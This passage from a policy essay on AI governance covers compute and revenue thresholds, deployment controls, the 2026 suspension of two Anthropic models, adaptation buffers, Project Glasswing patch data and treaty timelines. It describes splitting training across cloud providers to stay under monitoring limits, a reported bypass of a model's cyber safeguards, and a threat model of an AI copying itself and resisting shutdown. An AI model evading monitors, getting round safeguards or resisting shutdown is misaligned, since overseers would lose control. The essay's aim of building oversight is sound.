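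Testing after training makes more sense against misuse than against loss of control. A model that could help terrorists does no harm while it stays in a secure data center, but one that might escape its developers' control could be dangerous during training or testing. A coalition that mainly fears loss of control therefore has good reason to keep a ban on large training runs as well.

### Rules based on the developer's size

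Rules can also depend on a developer's revenue, as they do in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

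New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses a revenue threshold of $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Revenue is easy to audit, and measuring it doesn't require an estimate of algorithmic progress. A rule based on company revenue can also cover models that a company uses only internally, and it spares universities and startups the paperwork. Since the companies with the largest revenues tend to train the most capable models, such a rule suits a coalition that wants to supervise those models.

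A revenue limit works poorly when the goal is to control a fixed capability. Suppose a dangerous skill takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train when the rule takes effect, and efficiency improves tenfold a year. Two years later the skill takes 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $1 million at 2025 prices, and thousands of companies far below the revenue limit could afford it. A state laboratory or an investor-funded startup may have no revenue at all. The members could count research spending instead, but that would also miss more developers as training got cheaper.

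A size rule therefore needs an exception for small developers whose models turn out to be dangerous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports something close to this in a July 2026 statement published by the company. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whoever developed it, and welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and academia. That exemption is sensible as long as it depends on the model's capabilities. If regulators assumed that small developers have weak models, they would be relying on training to stay expensive.

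### Controlling who can use a model

Deployment controls apply to people who want to rent chips, use a model or download its weights. They include customer checks by cloud providers, staged release and limits on publishing weights.

In a customer check, a cloud provider verifies who is asking for a large amount of computing power, who owns the company and what the chips are for, much as a bank does before opening an account. The provider can then refuse the request or report it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which providers would also count each customer's chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and issue warnings as the total approached a regulatory limit. They wouldn't have to look at the customer's code or data.

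A customer can avoid such a warning by using several providers. A training run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. If each provider issued a warning at 35,000 chip-hours, a customer who split the work equally among three would trigger no warning unless the providers compared records. Splitting a training run across several sites is harder than doing it at one, but the methods are improving. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, training the same model would take only 700 chip-hours after two years, or about a month on one chip, and providers could hardly tell the customer from a student by counting chip-hours.

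Providers could also look for signs of AI training in power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, software recognised training runs correctly 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, but no one has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. None of these checks covers chips a developer owns. Barnett would reduce that gap by restricting chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large data centers instead.

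In a staged release, the developer first tests the model internally and then gives access to more and more people, perhaps beginning with a government and a few trusted companies. Early access also gives those companies time to fix their own weaknesses. The developer watches for misuse at each stage and can pause or reverse the release. This works only while the model stays on computers that the developer controls.

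Limits on publishing weights therefore have to take effect before release. A regulator could require the developer to keep a model's weights private if it fails a capability test, or until it passes one. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category, and argues that keeping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing to stop criminals. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from strict limits on open competitors, but the point about criminals holds regardless. Amodei also says that testing would have to be global to work, and would need China's participation. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons out of self-interest.

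### The US framework and the June 2026 withdrawal

In 2026 the United States combined a capability trigger with staged release. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom developers and officials would choose together. The order says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

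Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive naming Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered even foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, and it led the company to suspend both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House official, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make the model usable as a cyber weapon. Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as narrow and said it had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public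 models could also find. Outside testers, including the US government and AISI, had helped examine the safeguards for thousands of hours before release.

The models came back in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". According to DW, it then lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look proactively for security risks and deal with them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that access to Mythos 5 was at first restored only to a set of US organisations, and calls for a common method of judging the severity of a flaw in a model's safeguards. A coalition would need such a method too, or its members could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

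The case shows that a government can stop the use of a closed model within hours. But in a coalition, the same kind of order based on nationality would cut off allies along with adversaries, because the citizens of every other member would be foreign nationals. Rozenshtein notes that controls on the weights could even exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein thinks export control law could plausibly cover a model's weights, but in this case the weights never left Anthropic's servers. Only access to the model's abilities crossed the border, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains. An essay in the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that answering a user's question counts as releasing the technology behind the answer, though the government might argue that distillation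 makes access nearly equivalent to release. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. A coalition that wanted to restrict hosted models should settle in its treaty whether remote access counts as an export, and each member would need a law that covers access as well as copies of the weights.

The order had no effect on models that other companies had already published. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models' share of usage rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. Many people who lost access to a closed American model could switch to a Chinese open-weight model the same day, although it might be less capable.

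The withdrawal also changed what "voluntary" meant to other developers. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials approved a broad launch about two weeks later. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls now gives the government control over releases without a law from Congress or any public standard. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but calls for disclosure and access to the courts.

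The framework was reportedly complete in early August, but the administration did not publish it. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported later that month that a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the participating companies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Other states could hardly base a common rule on a test they cannot see. A coalition that used capability triggers would need tests that all its members could examine, even if it kept the most sensitive questions from the public.

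### A small biology model from outside the coalition

Suppose a company in a non-member state trains a ten-billion-parameter model on 330 billion tokens of genetic and protein sequences, which takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do this in 36 days for about $20,000 at 2025 rental prices. The model turns out to be good at helping a trained biologist make a virus more dangerous.

If the company were in a member state, the run would be just large enough to need approval under the draft treaty, although it might still be allowed as medical research. In a non-member state, the result would depend mostly on where the company got its chips and what it did with the finished model.

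| Control | Company trains on its own chips and keeps the model private | Company rents chips in a member state | Company publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | No effect | No effect, since the run is 50 times too small | No effect |
| Capability test | Members cannot order one | Possible if the rental contract requires it | Members can test the model, but only after its release |
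| Developer-size rule | No effect | No effect if the company has little revenue | No effect |
| Customer checks | No effect | Might catch it from the company's identity or stated purpose | Little effect, since users need few chips |
| Staged release and limits on publishing | No effect | Possible if the rental contract requires them | Members can remove copies from sites on their territory |

The members have their best chance of catching the project if the company rents chips from them. The run would not stand out for its computing power, because it takes only about 14,000 chip-hours. But a cloud provider that asks about the purpose of the work could refer biological projects to a specialist, who could demand a test before the company receives the finished weights. This would catch an honest company that had not thought about the danger, though a dishonest one could lie about its purpose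 or buy 16 chips of its own.

The members also have some influence if the company wants to sell access to their citizens. They can make a capability test a condition of entering their market, and a failed test would give them grounds to restrict access and press the company's government to act. If the company works in secret, the members are unlikely to learn about the model unless an insider reports it.

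Publishing the weights is the worst case. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 20 gigabytes and fit on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Sites in member states could delete their copies, but users elsewhere would keep sharing them. The US framework would not have helped even if an American company had trained the model, because the June order is triggered by cyber capabilities and doesn't mention biology.

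Testing the published model quickly would still be worthwhile, since the members would then know what a malicious user can do with it. Amodei worries that attackers have a large advantage in biology, because they may be able to act quickly while a defense against a new virus takes years. But Puri points out that a malicious user would still need a laboratory and the right materials, and the members can restrict access to those even after they lose control of the model.

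## Using the lead to build defenses

Members that can no longer keep a dangerous model from spreading can still make it less useful to attackers. Toner proposed the adaptation buffer for this purpose in April 2025. Restrictions only delay attackers from getting such a model, so in Toner's view the value of a lead depends on which defenses people can finish in the meantime.

### When the buffer opens and closes

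The buffer opens when people can clearly forecast that a dangerous capability is coming, which may be before any model has it. It closes when the capability becomes widely available. If the forecast comes w months before the first capable model, and the capability lag is T months, the buffer in months is

B = w + T.

If nobody recognises the capability until after the first model has it, w is negative and the buffer is shorter than the lag.

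AI-assisted hacking gives a rough example. In March 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic announced the much stronger Mythos Preview a month later, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 followed in August. If the March result counts as the warning, w was about one month, T was about four months, and the buffer lasted about five months.

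*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, were already funding work to harden infrastructure before AI systems that find vulnerabilities became common. This gave the agencies a buffer of at least two years.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to forecast better, which increases w. AI companies already run trials that measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon, and Toner wants more work of this kind. By April 2025 OpenAI had written that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner took this as a clear enough forecast and concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

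The other way is to delay wide release, which increases T. Toner supports the current pattern, in which companies keep their most advanced models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. But a delay only postpones a successful attack unless defenders use the time to fix weaknesses.

A coalition that bans large training runs would no longer have frontier models to test, so it would get less warning of what outsiders' models could do. But outsiders would also have no stronger model to distill, which should lengthen the lag.

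### Reducing harm from a capability that has spread

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences. The available defenses can be listed by the steps they act on. Compute thresholds and staged release act on the first two. Adaptation means accepting that the capability will spread and acting on the other three, much as building sea walls differs from cutting emissions in climate policy.

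Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to particular people. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write such emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. An avoidance measure makes the attempt harder or less attractive. For instance, the manufacturer can keep its employees' names and contact details private, and governments can make punishment more likely.

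Defense measures are meant to make the emails fail even when they arrive. The company can train its staff to recognise them, install software that flags suspicious messages, and restrict the most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them.

If the criminal still gets the files and sells them to a foreign state, remedies limit the damage. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones. Written plans are also often useless without experienced engineers, so the government can make working for the buyer less attractive to them.

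The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Losses total $50 million a year. If avoidance halves the attempts, defense halves the success rate, and remedies halve the loss from each success, the total falls to $6.25 million. But if AI then gets cheap enough for criminals to try ten times as often, losses rise to $62.5 million, more than at the start. Defenses therefore have to keep improving as access spreads.

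Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses and implements responses, measures whether they work, and starts again with whatever risk remains. They warn that society can be very slow to act on a known risk. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, partly because officials, companies and the public all had to accept the evidence. AI would require a much faster response.

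### Comparing deployment times with the buffer

A coalition can turn this into a practical test. For each capability it fears, its advisers list the defenses that would help, estimate how long each would take to reach most of the people who need it, and compare that time with B. The times for steps that must happen in sequence add up, but separate projects can run in parallel if there are enough people to do them.

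Defending against a software flaw involves finding it, checking that it is real, reporting it to the maintainers (the people responsible for the program), writing a fix, and getting users to install the fix. The best recent evidence on the middle steps comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

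Installation usually takes longer. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to install half of the patches for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and left some flaws open for more than a year. With the two weeks added, it takes about ten weeks after a flaw is reported for half of the users to be safe. That fits within a five-month buffer, but attackers can target the slower half. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 hit British hospitals and many other organisations through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

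Releasing a patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox started this way. An attacker with such a model doesn't need to discover a vulnerability, so each day that users go without installing a released patch becomes more dangerous.

Disclosure deadlines also affect this interval. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that Google's vulnerability research team will publish at 90 days even if no patch exists, and will cut the period to 30 days in 2028. If a patch then took the average two weeks, users would have 16 days to install it before the details became public. The shorter deadline puts pressure on software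 makers, but it will protect users only if they also install updates much faster than they did in Verizon's data.

### What defenders did with early access in 2026

The April announcement of *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a reason much like Toner's, that securing the world's software might take years while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to eleven other organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 more that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

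After a month, the partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

By October the count was much higher. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without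 any public record.

The public record covers open-source programs, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks each finding from discovery to repair. On 2 November it showed these totals.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
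| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The delay begins before patching, since people had not yet reviewed or reported most of the possible flaws. Several maintainers, many of them volunteers, had already told Anthropic in the spring that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send fewer reports.

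Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in early September, an increase of 208 in about eight weeks, or 26 a week. By a rough calculation, maintainers working at that pace would need more than three years to work through the 4,458 reports still open, even if no new ones arrived. They need to make fewer fixes than that total suggests, because some reports are mistaken, duplicate others or describe trivial flaws. The dashboard may also miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Even after allowing for these corrections, clearing the backlog would take longer than the five-month buffer.

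Companies that repair their own code can move faster because they don't have to persuade an unpaid volunteer to accept a report. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, they used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. A coalition that wants to use its lead well should probably spend more on maintainers' time than on finding additional flaws. AI can write many of the patches, but somebody has to review them because, as The Hacker News notes, they can introduce new weaknesses.

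Critics doubt that the findings matter as much as the totals suggest. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic had released too little detail for others to judge its claims. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found that Claude rated 91.5% of a sample of the findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

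VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly listed flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to criminals, or early access may have let defenders fix them first. The figure is consistent with both explanations, and it excludes all flaws still waiting for a patch. The complaints about severity and false alarms are better supported, and they strengthen the case for spending on review.

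Even the count of 629 patches doesn't show how many users are protected. Anthropic says on the dashboard that a released fix may not be widely installed, and it doesn't track installation. A coalition that runs a similar program should measure the share of hospitals, power companies and banks that have installed each important fix, because a patch protects them only if they install it before the buffer ends.

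Anthropic widened access for defenders in stages. In June it added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in August *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October it introduced three levels of access for vetted professionals. On a test of 50 attack scenarios, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users with the basic defensive level. They blocked none for users authorised to test systems by attacking them, and the model completed 34. Preventing misuse at that level depends on vetting, because a criminal who passed it would get the same help as a defender.

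### Finding weaknesses before anyone depends on them

Defenders would not have to hurry to install patches if the flaws weren't there. Ordinary testing can't guarantee that a program has no flaws. A fuzz test, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash, but it checks only those inputs. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

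A formal proof covers every input within stated limits. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared components that developers use to build programs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

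The guarantees are narrower than the number of libraries suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show 239 test programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux, and most servers use other chips. Some serious flaws also involve no crash, such as one Claude found in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker become an administrator without logging in.

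Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could make proofs cheap enough that defenders no longer have to rush to patch software. Galois sells formal verification, but the reasoning is sound for the kinds of flaw a proof covers. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning from the outset how users will adopt the verified versions. It also calls for other measures that can cover larger programs and deliver results sooner. With a buffer of only a few months, work on proofs would mostly help against the next threat.

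Flaws are much easier to fix before anyone relies on the flawed system, as the HAWK signature scheme shows. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

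No one had deployed HAWK, so no one had to warn users or install a fix. If banks and governments had already built it into their systems, they would have had to replace it in each one. Members could therefore benefit greatly from their lead by using their best models to test proposed standards and new infrastructure before adopting them.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The same model usually helps both attackers and defenders. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, describes a single run that cost $1.2 million. It produced 948 programs that each gave full control of a Linux machine, along with a patch for every flaw involved, at less than $1,300 per attack and patch. But an attack works immediately, while a patch protects users only after maintainers accept it and users install it.

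Attackers also need only one way in. Suppose a hospital's network has 100 exploitable flaws, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. With n flaws left, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This is over 99% at the start, 92% after the hospital fixes half of the flaws, 40% after it fixes 90 of them, and 5% when only one remains. Most of the protection comes from the later repairs, so an organisation that is a third of the way through its backlog has gained little.

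Defenders also have advantages. They can read their own source code and check new code before release, and a single repair to a shared library protects everyone who installs it. They can also limit what an intruder gains from any one flaw. Anthropic's May update recommends basic measures such as secure default settings, more than one proof of identity at login, and thorough activity logs, because these don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time. In the hospital example, these measures would reduce the damage from a break-in even if all 100 flaws remained.

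Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, as developers catch more flaws before release, but it also expects a dangerous period before then in which AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. The evidence from 2026 supports the prediction of a dangerous period. The long-run advantage depends partly on whether defenders keep access to better models than attackers have. Bernardi and colleagues hope that frontier systems will repair weaknesses before widely available systems can exploit them. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but does not want to rely on it. Most of the measures Toner lists do not require AI.

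### Engineered pathogens

For biology, Toner's list includes screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner is not a biosecurity expert and offers these only as a sketch. The list doesn't include deployment times, but past experience gives some idea of how long these measures take.

| Defense | When the work can start | How long it has taken |
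|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening | Before an attack | About 18 months from a US order to the planned start date |
| Protective equipment | Before an attack | About a year for US respirator supplies to recover after 2020 |
| Vaccine against a new pathogen | After the pathogen appears | 11 months to the first authorised Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials, and about another year to reach half the world |

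Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. President Biden ordered screening rules in October 2023, which were to apply to federally funded buyers from April 2025. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. Screening is weak if it covers only some suppliers, since a customer whom one company refuses can try another abroad. Recruiting more states therefore directly strengthens this defense, and a state can adopt screening without giving up any AI development.

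Protective equipment is simpler, because stockpiled masks protect even against pathogens that nobody has imagined yet. In 2020 American hospitals had to reuse disposable respirators, and regulators did not advise them to stop reusing decontaminated ones until April 2021. A country that waits for an attack before ordering equipment could face the same delay.

Vaccines differ from every cyber defense in the list, because developers can't finish one until they know which pathogen to target. During the buffer a coalition can only prepare, by building factories, arranging trials in advance and funding research on broad-spectrum drugs. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut the time from identifying a pathogen to having a vaccine ready to 100 days. Even if it succeeds, other measures would have to hold back an outbreak for more than three months.

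Slowing the spread greatly reduces the number of infections over that period. Suppose 100 people are infected when work on a vaccine begins. If cases double every week, about 1.6 million people are infected after 14 weeks. If masks and early detection stretch the doubling time to four weeks, about 1,100 are. These figures are invented, but they show why a government should fund equipment and monitoring even if it is mainly counting on a vaccine.

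All the times in the table are longer than a lag of three to seven months. But the buffer can be longer than the lag, because it starts with the forecast. If it started by April 2025, as Toner judged, defenders had 20 months by December 2026. That would have been enough time to introduce screening on the original American timetable and fill warehouses with masks, if governments had started at once.

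### Where the strategy may fail

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and the lag for that capability would then be close to zero. Operators of power grids and water systems may also be very hard to change. Toner argues that trying to keep the capability from spreading would still be a worse plan, because it would become steadily more invasive and less effective as training got cheaper.

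That reply is persuasive against permanent restrictions, but less so against temporary ones. If a defense takes 18 months to deploy and the buffer lasts five months, another year of delay could be worth more than anything defenders could do in those five months. Toner accepts limited delays and reports that many supporters of restrictions want only a year or two, so the practical disagreement is about how long a delay can last and what its drawbacks are. Deployment times help settle this, because a coalition that knows which defense it is waiting for can say how long the restriction should last and lift it once the defense is in place.

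Several threats may also arrive together. Suppose a new one appears every three months and a country's specialists need six months to deal with each. After a year they have dealt with two and have two more waiting. Toner doubts that society would cope well with several new kinds of misuse at once, along with economic disruption and international crises, all within a few years. Measures that help against many threats are the best protection in that situation, because people can start on them without a precise forecast. Backup power for hospitals, for example, is useful whether a hacker, a storm or a war causes the blackout.

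Defending against some attacks may always be harder than carrying them out. Biology is the most likely example, because attackers there have a head start, which worries Amodei. Preventing such attacks matters most, because remedies come too late for many people. Toner's measures are a partial answer, since they include keeping materials away from attackers as well as responding to attacks. But they offer no guarantee, and Toner acknowledges that AI-aided attacks could still cause huge damage.

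Toner excludes loss of control from the argument, but Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to one version of loss of control, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI systems until people can no longer oversee them. Regulators could restrict automation in high-stakes fields until the systems have proved trustworthy, require human approval for certain decisions, and remove harmful systems from critical roles. These measures all depend on people still being able to remove the system. If a coalition fears an AI that could prevent its own removal, it can't count on an adaptation buffer, because the danger could begin before the capability spreads to anyone else.

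## Putting the responses in order

The right order for the responses depends on how long each one takes and whether it will still be possible later. The members can lower a threshold within days, but recruiting states can take years, so they may have to start recruiting first even if they will need the lower threshold sooner. Waiting can also rule out some responses, since nobody can recall a published model.

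### How long treaties take to build and widen

The treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons show how slow a broad agreement can be. *The NPT at 50* (Kimball, 2018) traces the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to an Irish proposal at the United Nations in October 1958. The General Assembly called for negotiations in December 1961, and the United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical drafts in August 1967. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, with 46 parties. By May 1975 it had 91, and the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, now counts 191.

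The superpowers took almost six years to agree on a text, and the treaty entered into force about two and a half years later. An AI coalition that depends on the United States and China could easily follow the same pattern.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, governments negotiated for 12 years before opening it for signature in January 1993, and it entered into force more than four years later, on 29 April 1997. The state-by-state dates from the convention's own organisation, OPCW (2018), show that 87 states were parties on the first day. The United States and China had ratified it only four days earlier, and Russia followed in November. The convention now has 193 members.

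These totals don't show which states are missing or how late some of the most important ones joined. China and France stayed out of the NPT until 1992. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea joined in 1985 but withdrew in 2003. Iraq joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2009 and Syria in 2013. A coalition should judge its growth by the share of chips, chip production and leading developers it covers, not by the number of signatures.

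Governments can agree faster when they commit to less. Pax Silica grew from 7 signatories to 25 in about eight months, but its members didn't have to give up anything comparable to a weapon or a frontier model.

### How long it took to align chip controls

A few governments can also reach a strict agreement fairly quickly. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for its allies. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this a "major diplomatic gamble". China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The United States went first partly because Chinese companies were already buying as much equipment as they could, and partly to show its allies that it would bear the costs too.

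In December 2022 Fortune (2022) relayed a report that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to join, and the three governments reached an understanding in late January. Japan then issued national rules on 23 May 2023 and applied them from 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The Dutch government announced its rules on 8 March 2023, and its *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) gives 1 September as their start date.

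The process took almost 11 months, seven of them after the understanding. All three governments were close allies with working export control systems, so a coalition that includes rivals will probably need longer.

Chinese buyers used the delay to buy more equipment. TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023) put that quarter's purchases at $8.75 billion, with imports of lithography machines up almost fourfold. Taipei Times (2024) reported that lithography imports from the Netherlands reached $1.1 billion in December, almost 1,000% more than a year earlier. The Dutch licensing requirement was three months old by then, so it had not stopped deliveries at once. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, comments by equipment makers in 2024 suggested that many of the machines had not yet been installed.

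A coalition would face the same problem whenever it announced a tighter rule. Chipmaking equipment usually arrives six to twelve months after the order, so a new rule should also cover orders that suppliers haven't yet delivered.

### What later action cannot undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each development would be to reverse. The ratings are his judgements and assume controls like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

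| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers find ways to defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Training spreads over many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms improve; new methods or longer inference replace large training runs |
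| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can operate by itself |
| Politics | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states won't enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between states or they go to war | |

Efficiency gains are in the last column because a government can stop further research but can't make developers forget the more efficient training methods they already know. Those methods make every chip already sold more useful to them. Barnett thinks controls on computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

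Released models are there because anyone can copy the weights. If a developer has shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might be able to stop further spread, but they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. For the same reason, a state could hardly prove that it had deleted a model. A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be worse still. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, such as electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet, and warns that even these might fail.

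The reversible problems are mostly political, since a government that refuses inspectors today may accept them after a scare. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections even though they deeply distrusted each other. But technical problems can make political ones harder to solve. If a state can't be sure how many chips its rival has hidden, it has less reason to accept inspections itself.

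Coalition members can lower a compute threshold at any time, but they can't undo what developers trained or learned under the old one. They can recruit a state later, though it may have acquired many untracked chips by then. Limits on publishing a model only work if they are in place before its release. Defenses remain possible throughout, but people may suffer attacks that earlier work would have prevented.

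### Early steps that keep the options open

Barnett recommends five steps that governments could take now without halting AI development. The first is to find out where the chips are, at home and abroad, and to enforce export controls against smugglers. New chips could carry a tamper-resistant device that has to confirm their location before they run. Existing chips lack such devices, so each year of delay adds to the stock that inspectors would have to find by other means.

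Governments should also keep the supply chain concentrated, or at least let chipmaking equipment go only to places likely to accept inspections later. They should fund better monitoring technology, which has to distinguish training from inference and withstand attacks by a state. Current methods are mostly prototypes, and without reliable ones a coalition might have to switch off chips that people could have used safely.

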